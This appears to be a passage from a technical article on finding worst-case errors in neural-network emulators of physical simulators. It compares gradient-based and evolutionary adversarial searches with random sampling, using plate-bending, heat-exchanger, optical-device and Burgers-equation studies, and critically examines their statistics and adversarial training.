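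A few random draws can estimate the size of the worst change without finding its direction. *Structured Condition Numbers of Structured Tikhonov Regularization Problem and their Estimations* (2016) describes the method, which numerical analysts call statistical condition estimation. The tester applies a small random perturbation, measures the change in a single output, and divides the size of that change by the perturbation's length and by a known factor that depends only on the dimension. The average result is the length of the gradient.

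For the plate, the factor is about 1/80, so the tester multiplies each measured slope by 80. Combining the slopes from ten random directions typically gives the gradient's length to within about 20–25%. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) applies the same idea to an epidemic model that is hard to differentiate and reports good estimates from fairly few directions.

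A tester can apply this estimate to the emulator error to detect that a bad direction exists. The estimate holds only for steps short enough that the error changes in proportion to their length, and it also multiplies any numerical noise in the simulator by 80. With many outputs, random directions estimate the Frobenius norm of H instead of its largest singular value. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that the Frobenius norm is only an upper bound on that value. It is too large by a factor of √r, where r is the stable rank, so the factor is 6.4 if r is 41.

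### Inputs that are smooth random fields

The figure of 4,096 dimensions applies only if all the stiffness values can change independently, and in a smooth random field they can't. A Gaussian field of this kind is a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by an independent random weight. The weights are large for broad patterns and close to zero for fine ones.

The formula that Roy and colleagues used for columns also gives an effective dimension for the field if we replace the column lengths with the variances of the weights. If neighbouring points on the 64×64 grid have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation falls off with distance like a bell curve, the effective dimension is about 30.

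Adding independent noise at each point makes a smooth field unrealistic. Suppose neighbouring values in the field have a correlation of 0.99, and the noise has a standard deviation one tenth of the field's. The noise adds only 1% to the variance at each point but doubles the variance of the difference between neighbours. The perturbed field is visibly rougher than any field in the training set, so a large emulator error on it may not matter in ordinary use.

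The alternative is to draw the perturbation from the field's own distribution. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the field consists of 30 patterns with equal variance, and that the emulator has one output. The result depends on where the error gradient g lies:

- If g is a combination of the 30 patterns, a random draw typically reaches 1/√30, or 18%, of the maximum, compared with 1.6% for independent noise.
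- If g is perpendicular to all 30, such as a fine checkerboard, the error doesn't change to first order, however many perturbations the tester draws.
- If g has no particular relation to the patterns, only about 8.6% of its length lies among them, and the typical change is 1.6% of the maximum again.

Sampling from the field's own distribution therefore tests the directions that the field contains much better, but it doesn't test any others. Even within the 30 patterns, it rarely finds the worst case. About one draw in 240 reaches half of the largest change that the patterns allow, and fewer than one in 100 billion reach nine-tenths of it.

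The ignored directions may well include the most sensitive ones. If all the training fields are combinations of 30 patterns, the training error doesn't depend on how the network responds to any other input. So the network may respond strongly to a checkerboard pattern that barely affects the simulator. This matters only if real inputs ever contain such detail.

### Space-filling designs

Engineers often replace independent random draws with designs that spread the points more evenly. Latin hypercube sampling with N runs cuts the range of each input into N equal slices and puts exactly one point in each slice. A Sobol' sequence is a fixed list of points chosen to fill a box evenly. Both can estimate averages more accurately than the same number of independent draws.

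Latin hypercubes and Sobol' sequences don't make a rare failure much easier to find than independent random sampling does. Each point of a Latin hypercube, taken alone, is still a uniform random point in the input box. If failures fill a share p of the box, N points therefore hit N × p failures on average, the same as N independent draws would. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, a design with 1,000 points has at most a one in 10 million chance of finding a failure. The same is true of a Sobol' sequence with the usual randomisation.

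A Latin hypercube spaces its samples evenly along each input separately. This helps when the error depends mainly on one input, because the samples are certain to cover that input's whole range. The design doesn't guarantee the same coverage along a sensitive direction that combines small changes to thousands of inputs.

Covering the input combinations evenly would take an impossible number of points. Halving the range of each of the 4,096 inputs divides the input space into 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes, a number with 1,234 digits, so a design of 1,000 points leaves almost all of them empty. Even if the tester first reduces the field to 30 patterns, halving the range of each gives more than a billion boxes, and putting one point in each would take more than a billion simulator runs.

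## The plate-bending experiment

In a 2022 preprint, Zhang and Li, two statisticians at Pennsylvania State University, used Luo and Kareem's clamped plate to test whether the weakness known from image classifiers matters for emulators, whose inputs are not images. They published the peer-reviewed version, with the same numbers, in *Statistical Analysis and Data Mining* in 2023.

### The plate and the networks

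The simulator solves the Mindlin–Reissner equations, a standard model of a plate that bends and shears under a load. The plate is a unit square, 0.1 thick. The simulator's input is Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, on the 64×64 grid. The logarithm of the stiffness is a Gaussian random field with mean zero, so the median stiffness is 1.

The stiffness field is very smooth. Its correlation falls off with distance like a bell curve with a length scale of 0.5, half the width of the plate, which gives neighbouring grid points a correlation of 0.9995. The formula that gave an effective dimension of about 30 for a neighbour correlation of 0.99 gives about 2.5 here, so the 4,096 stiffness values vary in only a few independent ways.

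Zhang and Li ran the simulator on 2,024 random fields and kept 1,000 for testing. They trained two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position on a grid. One has 21 layers and predicts the displacement at 4,096 points. The other has 25 layers and predicts three measures of stress at each point, for a total of 12,288 numbers. Both designs come from Luo and Kareem.

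### Two one-step searches

Both searches start from g, the gradient of the network's squared error with respect to its input. This gradient has 4,096 entries, one for each stiffness value, and the algorithm that trains the network can also compute it quickly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

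It raises each input by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, which is the best small step when no input may change by more than ε.

The sign method ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, proposed following the gradient itself, rescaled to the same Euclidean length:

x′ = x + ε · (‖sign(g)‖ / ‖g‖) · g.

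For the gradient g = (0.5, 0.1), the sign method moves along (1, 1), which is 33.7° away from g. In general, the cosine of this angle is the sum of the absolute entries of g divided by √d‖g‖, where d is the number of inputs. The sign method follows the gradient exactly if all entries of g have the same absolute value, and is nearly perpendicular to it if one entry out of thousands dominates.

On the plate, both perturbations have a Euclidean length of 64ε, or 6.4 for the main budget of 0.1. The non-sign method can change a few points by much more than 0.1 if the gradient is concentrated there. Cheng and colleagues cut such entries back to ε, but the formula Zhang and Li used doesn't. Zhang and Li's budget therefore limits the root-mean-square change per point, not the largest change.

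A budget of 0.1 is about 10% of the median stiffness. Zhang and Li also used budgets of 0.01 and 1. A budget of 1 equals the median stiffness, so subtracting it would give about half of all points a negative stiffness, which is physically meaningless. They say the network's input is the stiffness itself, but don't explain how they avoided negative values. If they perturbed the logarithm instead, the stiffness would stay positive, but a change of 1 would multiply or divide it by about 2.7.

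Their formal definition of the search, which comes from classification, is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output at all. For a classifier, the size of that perturbation is the distance to the decision surface. The definition doesn't suit an emulator, because any perturbation normally changes an emulator's output a little, so the smallest one has no useful size. The two formulas avoid this problem by fixing the perturbation's size and determining only its direction.

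### How much the error rose

Both searches used the fixed-reference error as their objective. Zhang and Li then measured the emulator error with new simulator runs. The table gives this error as a mean squared error over the 1,000 test plates, for a budget of 0.1.

| Output | No perturbation | Sign method | Non-sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 112 | 1,013 | 1,806 |
| Stress | 856 | 4,373 | 7,813 |

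The non-sign method increased the mean squared error 16-fold for displacement and ninefold for stress, so the root-mean-square errors became about four and three times as large. For both outputs, the non-sign method added about twice as much squared error as the sign method with a perturbation of the same Euclidean length.

The simulator ran on the same perturbed plates, so the emulator's correct response to the new stiffness can't explain these increases. They are only lower bounds on the worst-case error, because each search took a single step and targeted a different quantity.

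It is harder to judge whether errors of this size would matter to an engineer, because Zhang and Li give no units and no relative error for individual plates. Luo and Kareem's loss sums the squared errors over all grid points. If Zhang and Li did the same and kept the same units, the typical displacement error at a point rose from 0.17 to 0.66. For comparison, the displacement at the centre of the plate was 2.35 in Luo and Kareem's grid test.

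### Comparison with random perturbations

To test whether random sampling would have revealed the problem, Zhang and Li perturbed 50 of the test plates in 100 random directions each. They used Gaussian noise, which makes every direction equally likely, with the same Euclidean length as the non-sign perturbation. This gave 5,000 squared errors for each budget. They plotted the distribution of the log errors alongside those from the two searches, which perturbed each of the same 50 plates once.

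At budgets of 0.1 and 1, the errors found by search were mostly larger than those from random perturbations. The average log error from the search was higher than the largest log error from all 5,000 random perturbations. This is consistent with the geometry of high dimensions, where the best of 100 random directions typically achieves only about 4% of the largest possible first-order change in a single output.

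At a budget of 0.01, the searched and random distributions overlapped substantially, although the searched errors were higher on average. Zhang and Li write that other budgets gave similar results to 0.1, but the increase at 0.01 must have been much smaller. If the change in the error is proportional to the step, the non-sign method would raise the displacement network's mean squared error from 112 to between 129 and 190 at this budget, depending on how closely the change lines up with the existing error. The failure therefore becomes severe only when the stiffness changes by several per cent at a typical point.

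Zhang and Li also ran a significance test on all 1,000 test plates. They perturbed each plate once at random and once with a search, then compared the two sets of squared errors with the Mann–Whitney U test. This test compares every searched error with every random one, a million pairs in all, and counts the pairs in which the searched error is larger. If the two distributions were the same, the expected count would be 500,000. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a count at least as high as the one observed.

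The table gives the p-values for the original networks and for those that Zhang and Li retrained to be more robust, as described below. For each group, the searched perturbations came from the method that had caused larger errors, which was the non-sign method for the original networks and the sign method for the retrained ones.

| Output and network | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
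| Displacement, original | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Displacement, retrained | 0.152 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Stress, original | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Stress, retrained | 0.107 | 0.353 | 1.000 |

The original networks did significantly worse in the searched directions at every budget, including 0.01, where the two distributions largely overlapped. With samples this large, the test can detect small differences. For two independent samples of 1,000, the count's standard deviation is about 12,900, so the p-value falls below 0.05 if the searched error is larger in just 52.1% of pairs, and below 0.001 if it is larger in 54%.

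*The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (American Statistical Association, 2016) warns that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. At a budget of 0.1, the searches increased the original displacement network's mean squared error 16-fold and the retrained network's by 16%, yet both p-values are below 0.001. Zhang and Li could have divided the count by a million to get the share of pairs in which the searched error was larger, which would have been more informative than the p-values.

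The Mann–Whitney test also assumes the two samples are independent, but here both came from the same 1,000 plates. Some plates are harder to predict than others, and this variation can hide a small increase in error that occurs on almost every plate. A paired test would compare the two errors for each plate and be more likely to detect the increase. The p-values of 0.107, 0.152 and 0.353 are therefore weak evidence that the retrained networks were equally accurate in both kinds of direction.

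Zhang and Li used a one-sided test of whether the errors found by the search were higher, so the p-value that rounds to 1.000 means that they tended to be lower, with the random perturbation producing the larger error in at least 54% of pairs. Zhang and Li interpret this result as no significant difference, but a two-sided test would have found a highly significant one. At this budget the search did worse than choosing a direction at random, probably because the gradient at the original plate poorly predicts the error so far away. The retrained stress network may still have directions that produce large errors at that distance.

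### Effects on uncertainty estimates

Zhang and Li tested how much the bad directions would distort an uncertainty calculation. They used the simulator and each network to calculate the first and second moments of every output, which describe its mean and spread. They then calculated each network's relative error, which is the norm of the difference between its moments and the simulator's, divided by the norm of the simulator's moments.

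The original networks' moments were wrong by 0.1% on both unperturbed and randomly perturbed plates. When the non-sign method perturbed every plate by a budget of 0.1, the error rose to 0.4% for the mean displacement, 0.7% for its second moment, and 0.9% for both stress moments. The increase is sharp relative to the original error, as Zhang and Li say, but every error stayed below 1%. Errors on individual plates probably largely cancel in the average. The test is also much harsher than a real uncertainty calculation, in which the plates would not all deviate in the network's worst direction.

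Another of Zhang and Li's tests suggests that random perturbations can reveal the problem. For each plate, they measured how much a perturbation changed the simulator's output and how much it changed the network's. For the original networks, the distributions of these two changes barely overlapped, whether the perturbations were random or found by search. A tester who compared the two would have seen that something was wrong without searching for a bad direction.

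The random perturbations could show this mismatch without producing large errors because the networks already had some error on unperturbed plates. Suppose a network's existing error is 10, and a random perturbation moves the simulator's output by 0.1 and the network's by 2. The network's response is 20 times too large, but if the change in error is perpendicular to the existing error, the total error rises only to about 10.2. Random testing could therefore detect that the network responded wrongly to this kind of input, even though it missed the size of the worst error.

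### Rough perturbations of a smooth field

The searches could change every stiffness value separately, so they produced rougher fields than any plate drawn from Luo and Kareem's distribution would have. The training fields contain almost no fine detail. If the logarithm of the stiffness has a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring values typically differ by about 3%. Random noise with a budget of 0.1 adds differences between neighbours of about 14% of the median stiffness, which makes the field between four and five times as rough. A perturbation from the sign method changes the difference between two neighbours by either 0 or 0.2.

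The perturbations found by the search probably lie mostly outside the few smooth patterns that make up the training fields, though Zhang and Li don't describe the perturbations' spatial pattern. With 1,024 runs and an effective dimension of about 2.5, the training data cover those smooth patterns densely but contain almost no information about other patterns. A large error on a rough plate is therefore an error outside the range of the training data.

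Roughness alone doesn't explain the failure, though. Random noise of the same length also takes a plate far outside the training distribution, but it caused much smaller errors. The error depended on the direction of the change, and the directions that caused large errors in the original networks were harmless to the retrained ones.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the training data so that the network learns to predict their outputs correctly. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) points out that each perturbed input for an emulator needs a new simulation. The perturbations also have to change as the network changes. With 1,024 training plates and the 500 training passes that Luo and Kareem used, new outputs for every pass would take 512,000 simulator runs.

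Zhang and Li avoided these runs by keeping the old output. Their modified loss is

0.8 · J(x, y) + 0.2 · J(x + δ(x), y),

where J is the squared error, y is the simulator's output for the original plate, and δ(x) is the non-sign perturbation with a budget of 0.1, recomputed from the current network during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained classifiers with the same kind of loss, with equal weights on the two terms. They described it as using a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points".

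Random perturbations would have been a poor substitute for searched ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers on images with random noise, the sign method still caused errors on 86–90% of the images, about the same as the 89.4% without noise. Training on searched perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

The next table gives the mean squared errors of both pairs of networks at a budget of 0.1, again measured against new simulator runs. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the sign method and the second for the non-sign method.

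| Output and network | No perturbation | Directions from the original network | Directions from the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, original | 112 | 1,013 / 1,806 | 112 / 105 |
| Displacement, retrained | 110 | 101 / 101 | 127 / 115 |
| Stress, original | 856 | 4,373 / 7,813 | 900 / 844 |
| Stress, retrained | 729 | 825 / 836 | 855 / 803 |

The retrained networks' errors grew by at most 16% for displacement and 17% for stress, whereas the original networks' errors had grown 16-fold and ninefold. The retrained networks' errors in the moments stayed at 0.1% or less. These networks also responded to perturbations more like the simulator did, and for displacement the two distributions of responses were similar in shape and range.

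Each network was sensitive mainly to its own worst directions. The perturbations that increased the original displacement network's error 16-fold slightly reduced the retrained network's error, and the retrained network's worst directions hardly affected the original. This is good evidence that the sensitivity comes from the particular network, not from the perturbed plates being inherently hard to predict. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, by contrast, the original classifier still misclassified 40.9% of images perturbed to fool the retrained one.

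Accuracy on unperturbed plates improved by 2% for displacement and 15% for stress. Zhang and Li conclude that the gain in robustness did not reduce average accuracy. But they report only one network of each kind, and networks trained the same way from different random starting weights can easily differ by 2%. The comparison also covers only one simulator and one type of network, so it doesn't show how common the failure is or how often retraining fixes it.

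Zhang and Li tested the retrained networks only with one-step searches, the same kind they had used in training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe how such tests can make image classifiers seem more robust than they are. A classifier trained on one-step perturbations can suddenly become very accurate on them, sometimes more accurate than on unperturbed images, while its accuracy against a multi-step search falls to almost zero. It has learned to give the right answer at the exact distance used in training, but not at shorter distances in the same direction. One of their classifiers, trained with a fixed perturbation size, did well near that size but failed at a quarter of it.

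The retrained emulators don't show such an extreme pattern, since their errors rose in their own searched directions. They do seem to have become most robust to the search used in training, because the non-sign method caused larger errors in the original networks, while the sign method caused larger errors in the retrained ones. A search with several steps, or with a budget between 0.01 and 0.1, might find larger errors than those in the table.

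### The old output as the target

Keeping the old output rewards the network for responding less to its input. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out the effect for a linear model with one output and slopes β. If each training input moves in its worst direction by a Euclidean length ε and the target stays fixed, the squared error becomes

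(|original error| + ε‖β‖)².

The extra term penalises steep slopes, whether or not the simulator's true response is steep.

A small penalty can be useful when the model has more slopes than training runs, because many sets of slopes then fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, below a certain budget, this training gives the perfect fit with the smallest slopes. That model's output doesn't change when the input moves in a direction absent from the training data. Above a second, larger budget, all the slopes are zero and the model gives the same output for every input.

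For example, suppose the simulator is F(x) = 10x, with training runs at −1 and 1. If all the weight is on the perturbed inputs, the fitted slope is 10, the correct value, for any budget below 1 and zero for any budget above 1.

This plausibly explains the plate results, although the networks are not linear and most of the weight in their loss was on the unperturbed plates. The training fields barely constrain the networks' response to fine detail, and the modified loss pushes that response towards zero. Fine, irregular changes in stiffness largely average out in the displacement of the whole plate, so a response near zero is close to correct.

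The same target is wrong for a smooth change in stiffness. If a plate has a stiffness of 1 everywhere, adding 0.1 at every point is a change of the same size as the perturbations in the experiment. Displacement is inversely proportional to overall stiffness, so it falls by 9% everywhere, but the modified loss would train the network to predict no change.

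## Comparing search with random testing on equal terms

On the plate, each search took a single gradient step and still found larger errors than 100 random perturbations, even though this setup favoured random testing. Other studies favour the search by letting it evaluate the emulator thousands of times and comparing it with a few dozen random draws, so part of the gap may come from the extra evaluations. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of evaluations and the same admissible inputs, and it measures the emulator's error, not just the change in its output.

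### Searches that need no gradients

Differential evolution and the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) only feed inputs to the emulator and score the outputs, so they work even when a tester cannot access the emulator's derivatives or when the derivatives do not guide the search well.

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate perturbations and builds new ones from the differences between them:

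v = b + F(r − s).

Here b is the best candidate so far, r and s are two other members of the population chosen at random, and F is a scaling factor, which Roy and colleagues drew between 0.5 and 1 for their heat-exchanger models. The new candidate v replaces an old one only if it scores higher. The steps are large at first because the members are far apart, and they shrink as the population gathers around good candidates.

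In the heat-exchanger search, a candidate is a list of pairs, each giving an input's number and its new value. Values are in standard deviations from the training mean and must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the search may change only one input, and b = (1.2, 0.9), r = (40, 0.5), s = (38, 0.1) and F = 0.5. Then v = (2.2, 1.1). The program rounds 2.2 to input 2, the inlet temperature, and lowers 1.1 to 1, so it tries an inlet temperature one standard deviation above the mean.

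CMA-ES draws each candidate x = m + σy from a normal distribution, where m is the centre, σ is the overall step size and y is a random vector with covariance matrix C. In each generation it ranks the candidates by score, moves m towards the best ones, and changes C to stretch the distribution along the directions in which successful candidates lay. The step size σ grows when successive moves of m point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

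The matrix C has 528 separate entries for 32 inputs and 8.4 million for the plate's 4,096 inputs. This form of CMA-ES is therefore practical for tens or hundreds of inputs, but not for a full stiffness field.

### The heat-exchanger results

Roy and colleagues published their heat-exchanger study in March 2026. They used 1,236 of their 1,546 simulations for training and searched around each of the other 310. The 102 inputs are the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points along its length. The outputs are the pressure and three velocity components.

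The budget limited how many inputs could change (1, 3, 5 or 10). The search could replace each chosen value with any value within one standard deviation of the training mean, so an unusual value could move a long way. A search succeeded if the output changed by more than 30%. The table gives the share of test inputs on which the search succeeded, then the share for random changes under the same limits.

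| Model | One input changed | Three inputs changed | Ten inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% / 0.3% | 13.1% / 0.3% | 36.1% / 0.6% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% / 0.0% | 22.6% / 0.0% | 62.3% / 1.6% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% / 0.6% | 25.2% / 1.9% | 29.6% / 8.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% / 0.3% | 94.5% / 1.0% | 100% / 8.7% |

The gap was largest for S-DeepONet with three input values changed, where the search succeeded on 94.5% of test inputs and random changes succeeded on 1.0%. S-DeepONet processes the heat-flux profile one point at a time, in order, and the successful changes clustered on the last few points.

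### Fifty draws against thousands

Random testing had 50 tries per test input. With three inputs to change, the search started with 120 candidates, more than twice the number of random tries, and kept a population of that size for up to 150 generations, for a total of up to 18,000 evaluations.

The random success rates are all multiples of one input in 310, so they probably give the share of inputs on which at least one of the 50 tries succeeded. For S-DeepONet, 1.0% is three inputs. If every test input were equally vulnerable, each random try would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, and 18,000 tries per input would succeed on about 97% of inputs, slightly more than the search achieved. If random changes could succeed only on those three inputs, the rate would stay at 1.0%. The rate at equal budgets could be anywhere between these two figures, so we can't tell from the published comparison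 how much better the search is.

Most tries in the random test also went to inputs that hardly matter. If the test picks three of the 102 inputs at random, only about one try in 580 includes at least two of the last three points of the profile. A tester who knew that S-DeepONet processes the profile in order could instead set each group of three neighbouring points to the highest allowed value and then to the lowest, which takes 196 evaluations. When only one input may change, setting each input to its two limits takes 204 evaluations.

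Differential evolution also did not always find the largest change. Roy and colleagues ran a 100-step gradient search on a smaller set of test inputs, and the better method depended on the network. With ten values changed in each input, the gradient search succeeded on 82% of test inputs for NOMAD, compared with 66% for differential evolution. For S-DeepONet, the gradient search succeeded on 44% and differential evolution on 100%.

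### Real changes in pressure

Roy and colleagues measure how much the emulator's output changes and call this an error, but the change can be large even for a perfect emulator. They report no simulator runs at the changed inputs. The measure does make sense for a faulty sensor, because a wrong reading doesn't change the real heat exchanger.

Every successful single-input change altered the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature for three of the four models, and 79% did for the fourth, S-DeepONet. The published figures don't separate the two inputs. Faster flow needs more pressure to drive it, so the simulator's pressure must change when the velocity does.

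Published data allow a rough estimate of how much. *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives pressures for 173 test cases from the same set of simulations. The average pressure over one cross-section ranged from 5.04 to 7.38 kPa, while the inlet velocity ranged from 4 to 5 m/s. If velocity alone caused this variation, pressure would grow roughly as velocity to the power 1.7. The search could set the velocity anywhere from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s. On that assumption, raising it from 4 to 4.77 m/s would increase the true pressure by about 35%.

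The next table applies this estimate to velocities spread evenly between 4 and 5 m/s. It compares the share of inputs on which a perfect emulator's pressure would change by a given amount with the success rates Roy and colleagues measured for single-input changes.

| Size of change | Perfect emulator, rough estimate | Four trained models |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 99% | 87–100% |
| More than 20% | 44% | 52–71% |
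| More than 30% | 9% | 9–25% |
| More than 40% | 0% | 0% |

The match is partly luck, because the estimate covers only average pressure while the measured change covers all four output fields. But the match suggests that a perfect emulator would have "failed" this test about as often as MIMONet and NOMAD did.

The separate output fields give mixed evidence on whether the emulators were following the simulator. In the single-input cases above 30%, two of the velocity components changed by 13–17% on average, close to the 17–19% change in inlet velocity that such a case would need. In each field, the outputs of MIMONet and NOMAD also changed by nearly the same amount despite the models' different designs, as they would if both were following the simulator. However, pressure changed by 61–73%, about twice the estimate.

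Part of that excess may come from emulator error or from the pressure scale. Absolute pressure in the data varies only between 98,450 and 102,380 Pa, so the 70% change can hardly refer to that. It probably refers to pressure measured from some other zero point, and the percentage depends on which one.

Changing only the velocity still gives an input typical of the training data. Velocity, temperature and peak heat flux were each drawn at random for the training runs, and velocities from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s were all common. The models' test error of about 1.5% is an average over inputs like these, so most of the large changes in prediction that come from changing a single input are probably correct.

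### Spikes in a sine-shaped profile

Changing three of the 100 points in the heat-flux profile, by contrast, adds little heat. The average flux in the training data is 12.6 kW/m², so raising three points from near zero to the highest allowed value, 18.9 kW/m², adds about 4.5% to the total. The simulator's output is unlikely to change by 30% in response, so the large changes in S-DeepONet's output are probably mostly error. A few simulator runs at the changed inputs, taking 45–90 minutes each, would have shown whether they are.

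The changed inputs look nothing like the training data. Roy and colleagues write that they all lie within the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training inputs, reasoning that each new value is within one standard deviation of the mean. That isn't enough to place an input inside the hull, because the hull also depends on how the inputs vary together.

Every training profile has the form q sin(πz/H), where q is the peak flux, z is the position and H is the length of the wall. A weighted average of such profiles is another sine curve with an averaged peak. If one point changes and its neighbours don't, the profile is no longer a sine curve, so it lies outside the convex hull of the training profiles.

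The departure from the training data is greatest where S-DeepONet is most sensitive. At 1% of the length from the end, the sine is 0.03, so even a peak flux of 20 kW/m² gives 0.6 kW/m² there. The lowest value the search could substitute was 6.3 kW/m², ten times as much, because Roy and colleagues used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole profile. This substitution creates a spike at the end of the wall, unlike any profile in the training runs.

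If admissible inputs must have a sine-shaped profile, only velocity, temperature and peak flux can vary. Random testing works well in three dimensions, and the 310 held-out runs already cover these three densely. The S-DeepONet result matters only if users will run the emulator on profiles with spikes.

### A simulated optical neural operator

Roy, Yoo and colleagues made a much fairer comparison in an October 2026 study of a neural operator that runs partly on light. A lens can compute a Fourier transform, which splits a field into waves, and a patterned mask can then strengthen or weaken each wave. The researchers simulated four such optical layers and built no hardware.

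The perturbations are manufacturing and alignment imperfections. Each of the four layers has eight, such as how far the mask has shifted and how much light leaks between neighbouring pixels. A device is one setting of these 32 numbers, each within its tolerance. The input to the equation stays the same, so the correct output does too, and any rise in error comes from the emulator.

For each of 120 trained models, Roy and colleagues compared the worst of 1,000 random devices with the worst device that several searches found. The models covered four tasks and six training methods, with five random starts for each combination. The tasks were flow through a porous material, a two-dimensional fluid flow, flow in a cavity with a moving lid, and the heat exchanger. The researchers selected the worst device from the searches using 64 test inputs, then scored it on the remaining inputs. They selected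 the worst random device using the same inputs that they scored it on, which gave random testing a small advantage.

In every model, the device found by search had a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest random-device error, with a median of 1.63.

The searches had used 16,256 evaluations per model, so Roy and colleagues gave random sampling the same number on 24 of the models. They tried uniform draws, a Sobol' sequence, random corners (each tolerance set at random to one of its two limits), and a mixture that alternated corners with uniform draws.

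| Sampling method, 16,256 devices | Searched error ÷ worst sampled error | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.21–2.26 | 1.53 |
| Sobol' sequence | 1.19–2.16 | 1.50 |
| Random corners | 1.00–1.90 | 1.16 |

Taking sixteen times as many uniform draws hardly helped. Random corners did much better, coming within 10% of the error found by search in 8 of the 24 models. The mixture did about as well as the corners, with ratios within 0.06 of theirs. Roy and colleagues also tried 100,000 uniform draws for one model on each task. No draw matched the error found by search, and on the inputs used for the search, the worst draw reached only 47–68% of it.

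They explain the slow progress with a simple model in which the error is a sum of D equal contributions, one from each tolerance. The worst device puts every tolerance at its bad limit. In a random device, the contributions partly cancel. The rise in error from the average device to the worst one is then larger than the rise to the worst of N random devices by a factor of about

√(3D / (2 ln N)).

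For 32 tolerances, the factor is 2.6 with 1,000 draws, 2.2 with 16,256 and 2.0 with 100,000. Corner sampling divides it by √3 because every tolerance is at a limit, which gives about 1.3 with 16,256 draws. Real errors don't add up this simply, and some measured factors were as high as 5.4. But the formula shows why more draws help so little and why corners are a good first test. It also predicts a smaller gap with fewer dimensions, and when all four layers shared the same eight settings, the searched error was only 1.07 to 1.44 times the worst of 200 random devices.

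Gradients helped far more than extra random samples. For models trained on random devices, the strongest single method on three of the tasks was a 30-step gradient search that started near the centre of the tolerance range. It reached 97–100% of the highest error that any method found. CMA-ES reached 73–90% after 1,200 evaluations and was still improving. Differential evolution on its own never found the device with the highest error, but it ran for only 12 generations.

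Corner sampling fell short partly because some of the worst devices were not at corners. For many models trained on random devices, the worst device had unusually sharp pixels and almost no mask shift, probably because the models had adapted to slightly blurred hardware. Testing only the most degraded devices would have missed these models' largest errors.

The gap sometimes disappeared when the random manufacturing errors changed. Besides its 32 tolerances, each device has small fixed errors in every pixel, and the searches used one set of them. Roy and colleagues kept the searched tolerances, drew 20 new sets of pixel errors and added detector noise. In 116 of the 120 models, the searched device's average error was still at least as large as that of the worst of 200 random devices. In the other four, the ratio of the searched device's error to the worst random device's fell as low as 0.67.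 All four were cavity-flow models whose training had included searched devices. For them, the pixel errors mattered about as much as the tolerances, and the search had partly exploited the one set it used. A second search that averaged over eight sets also fell short of the worst random device in the same four models.

A search also has to target the quantity that matters. The main searches maximised the error over the whole output field. For one heat-exchanger model, 297 of the 1,000 random devices had a larger error in average pressure than the searched device. When Roy and colleagues searched for the largest pressure error instead, they found one 2.45 times the largest among the random devices. They ran this search on 39 heat-exchanger models, and in 11 of them the searched device had an average pressure error above 1% while none of the random devices did.

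All these figures depend on tolerances that Roy and colleagues chose as representative rather than measured on real hardware. The gap between search and random testing also grows with the tolerances. Across nine models, the error found by search was 1.04 to 1.31 times the worst error among 200 random devices at a quarter of the chosen tolerances, and 1.43 to 2.36 times at the full tolerances.

### Training on searched devices

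One of the six training methods used search during training. It took a network already trained on random devices and trained it for another 30 passes through the data. About half of the batches used a device found by two gradient steps, and the rest used a random device. The correct output doesn't depend on the device, so this method avoids the wrong targets that Zhang and Li's method can produce on the plate.

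This method gave the lowest searched error in all 20 combinations of task and random start. Compared with 30 more passes on random devices alone, it cut the searched error by an average of 22% for porous flow, 13% for fluid flow, 44% for cavity flow and 16% for the heat exchanger. It also did best against CMA-ES and the corner searches, which were not used in training. However, each batch with a searched device needed two extra gradient calculations, so the two methods did not use equal computing time.

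### Active learning on the Burgers equation

In April 2026, Roy and colleagues tested whether search could also choose better training data. They trained a DeepONet to predict the solution of the Burgers equation from 64 starting values. They perturbed these values by adding a smooth bump up to 0.3 high and about 20 points wide. The errors they report compare the emulator's output with the solver's output for the same perturbed input.

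The active-learning method starts with 50 solver runs and trains the network on them. It then uses differential evolution to find bumps that the network handles badly, adds 20 new runs, and retrains, repeating these steps until it has 600 runs. Some of the new runs contain bumps like those the search found, with the solver's correct output as the target. The rest use ordinary smooth inputs to preserve accuracy on unperturbed cases.

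They also tested a network with a denoising stage, which compresses the 64 values to 32 numbers, expands them again, and blends the result with the original. The table compares five networks, each trained on 600 solver runs.

| Training data and network | Error without bump | Error with searched bump |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 40% smooth inputs, 60% with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
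| Smooth inputs, denoising stage | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning, denoising stage | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Training on random bumps alone removed 63% of the error with a searched bump. Only two numbers describe a bump, its position and its height, so a few hundred random examples cover the possibilities well and search has little advantage.

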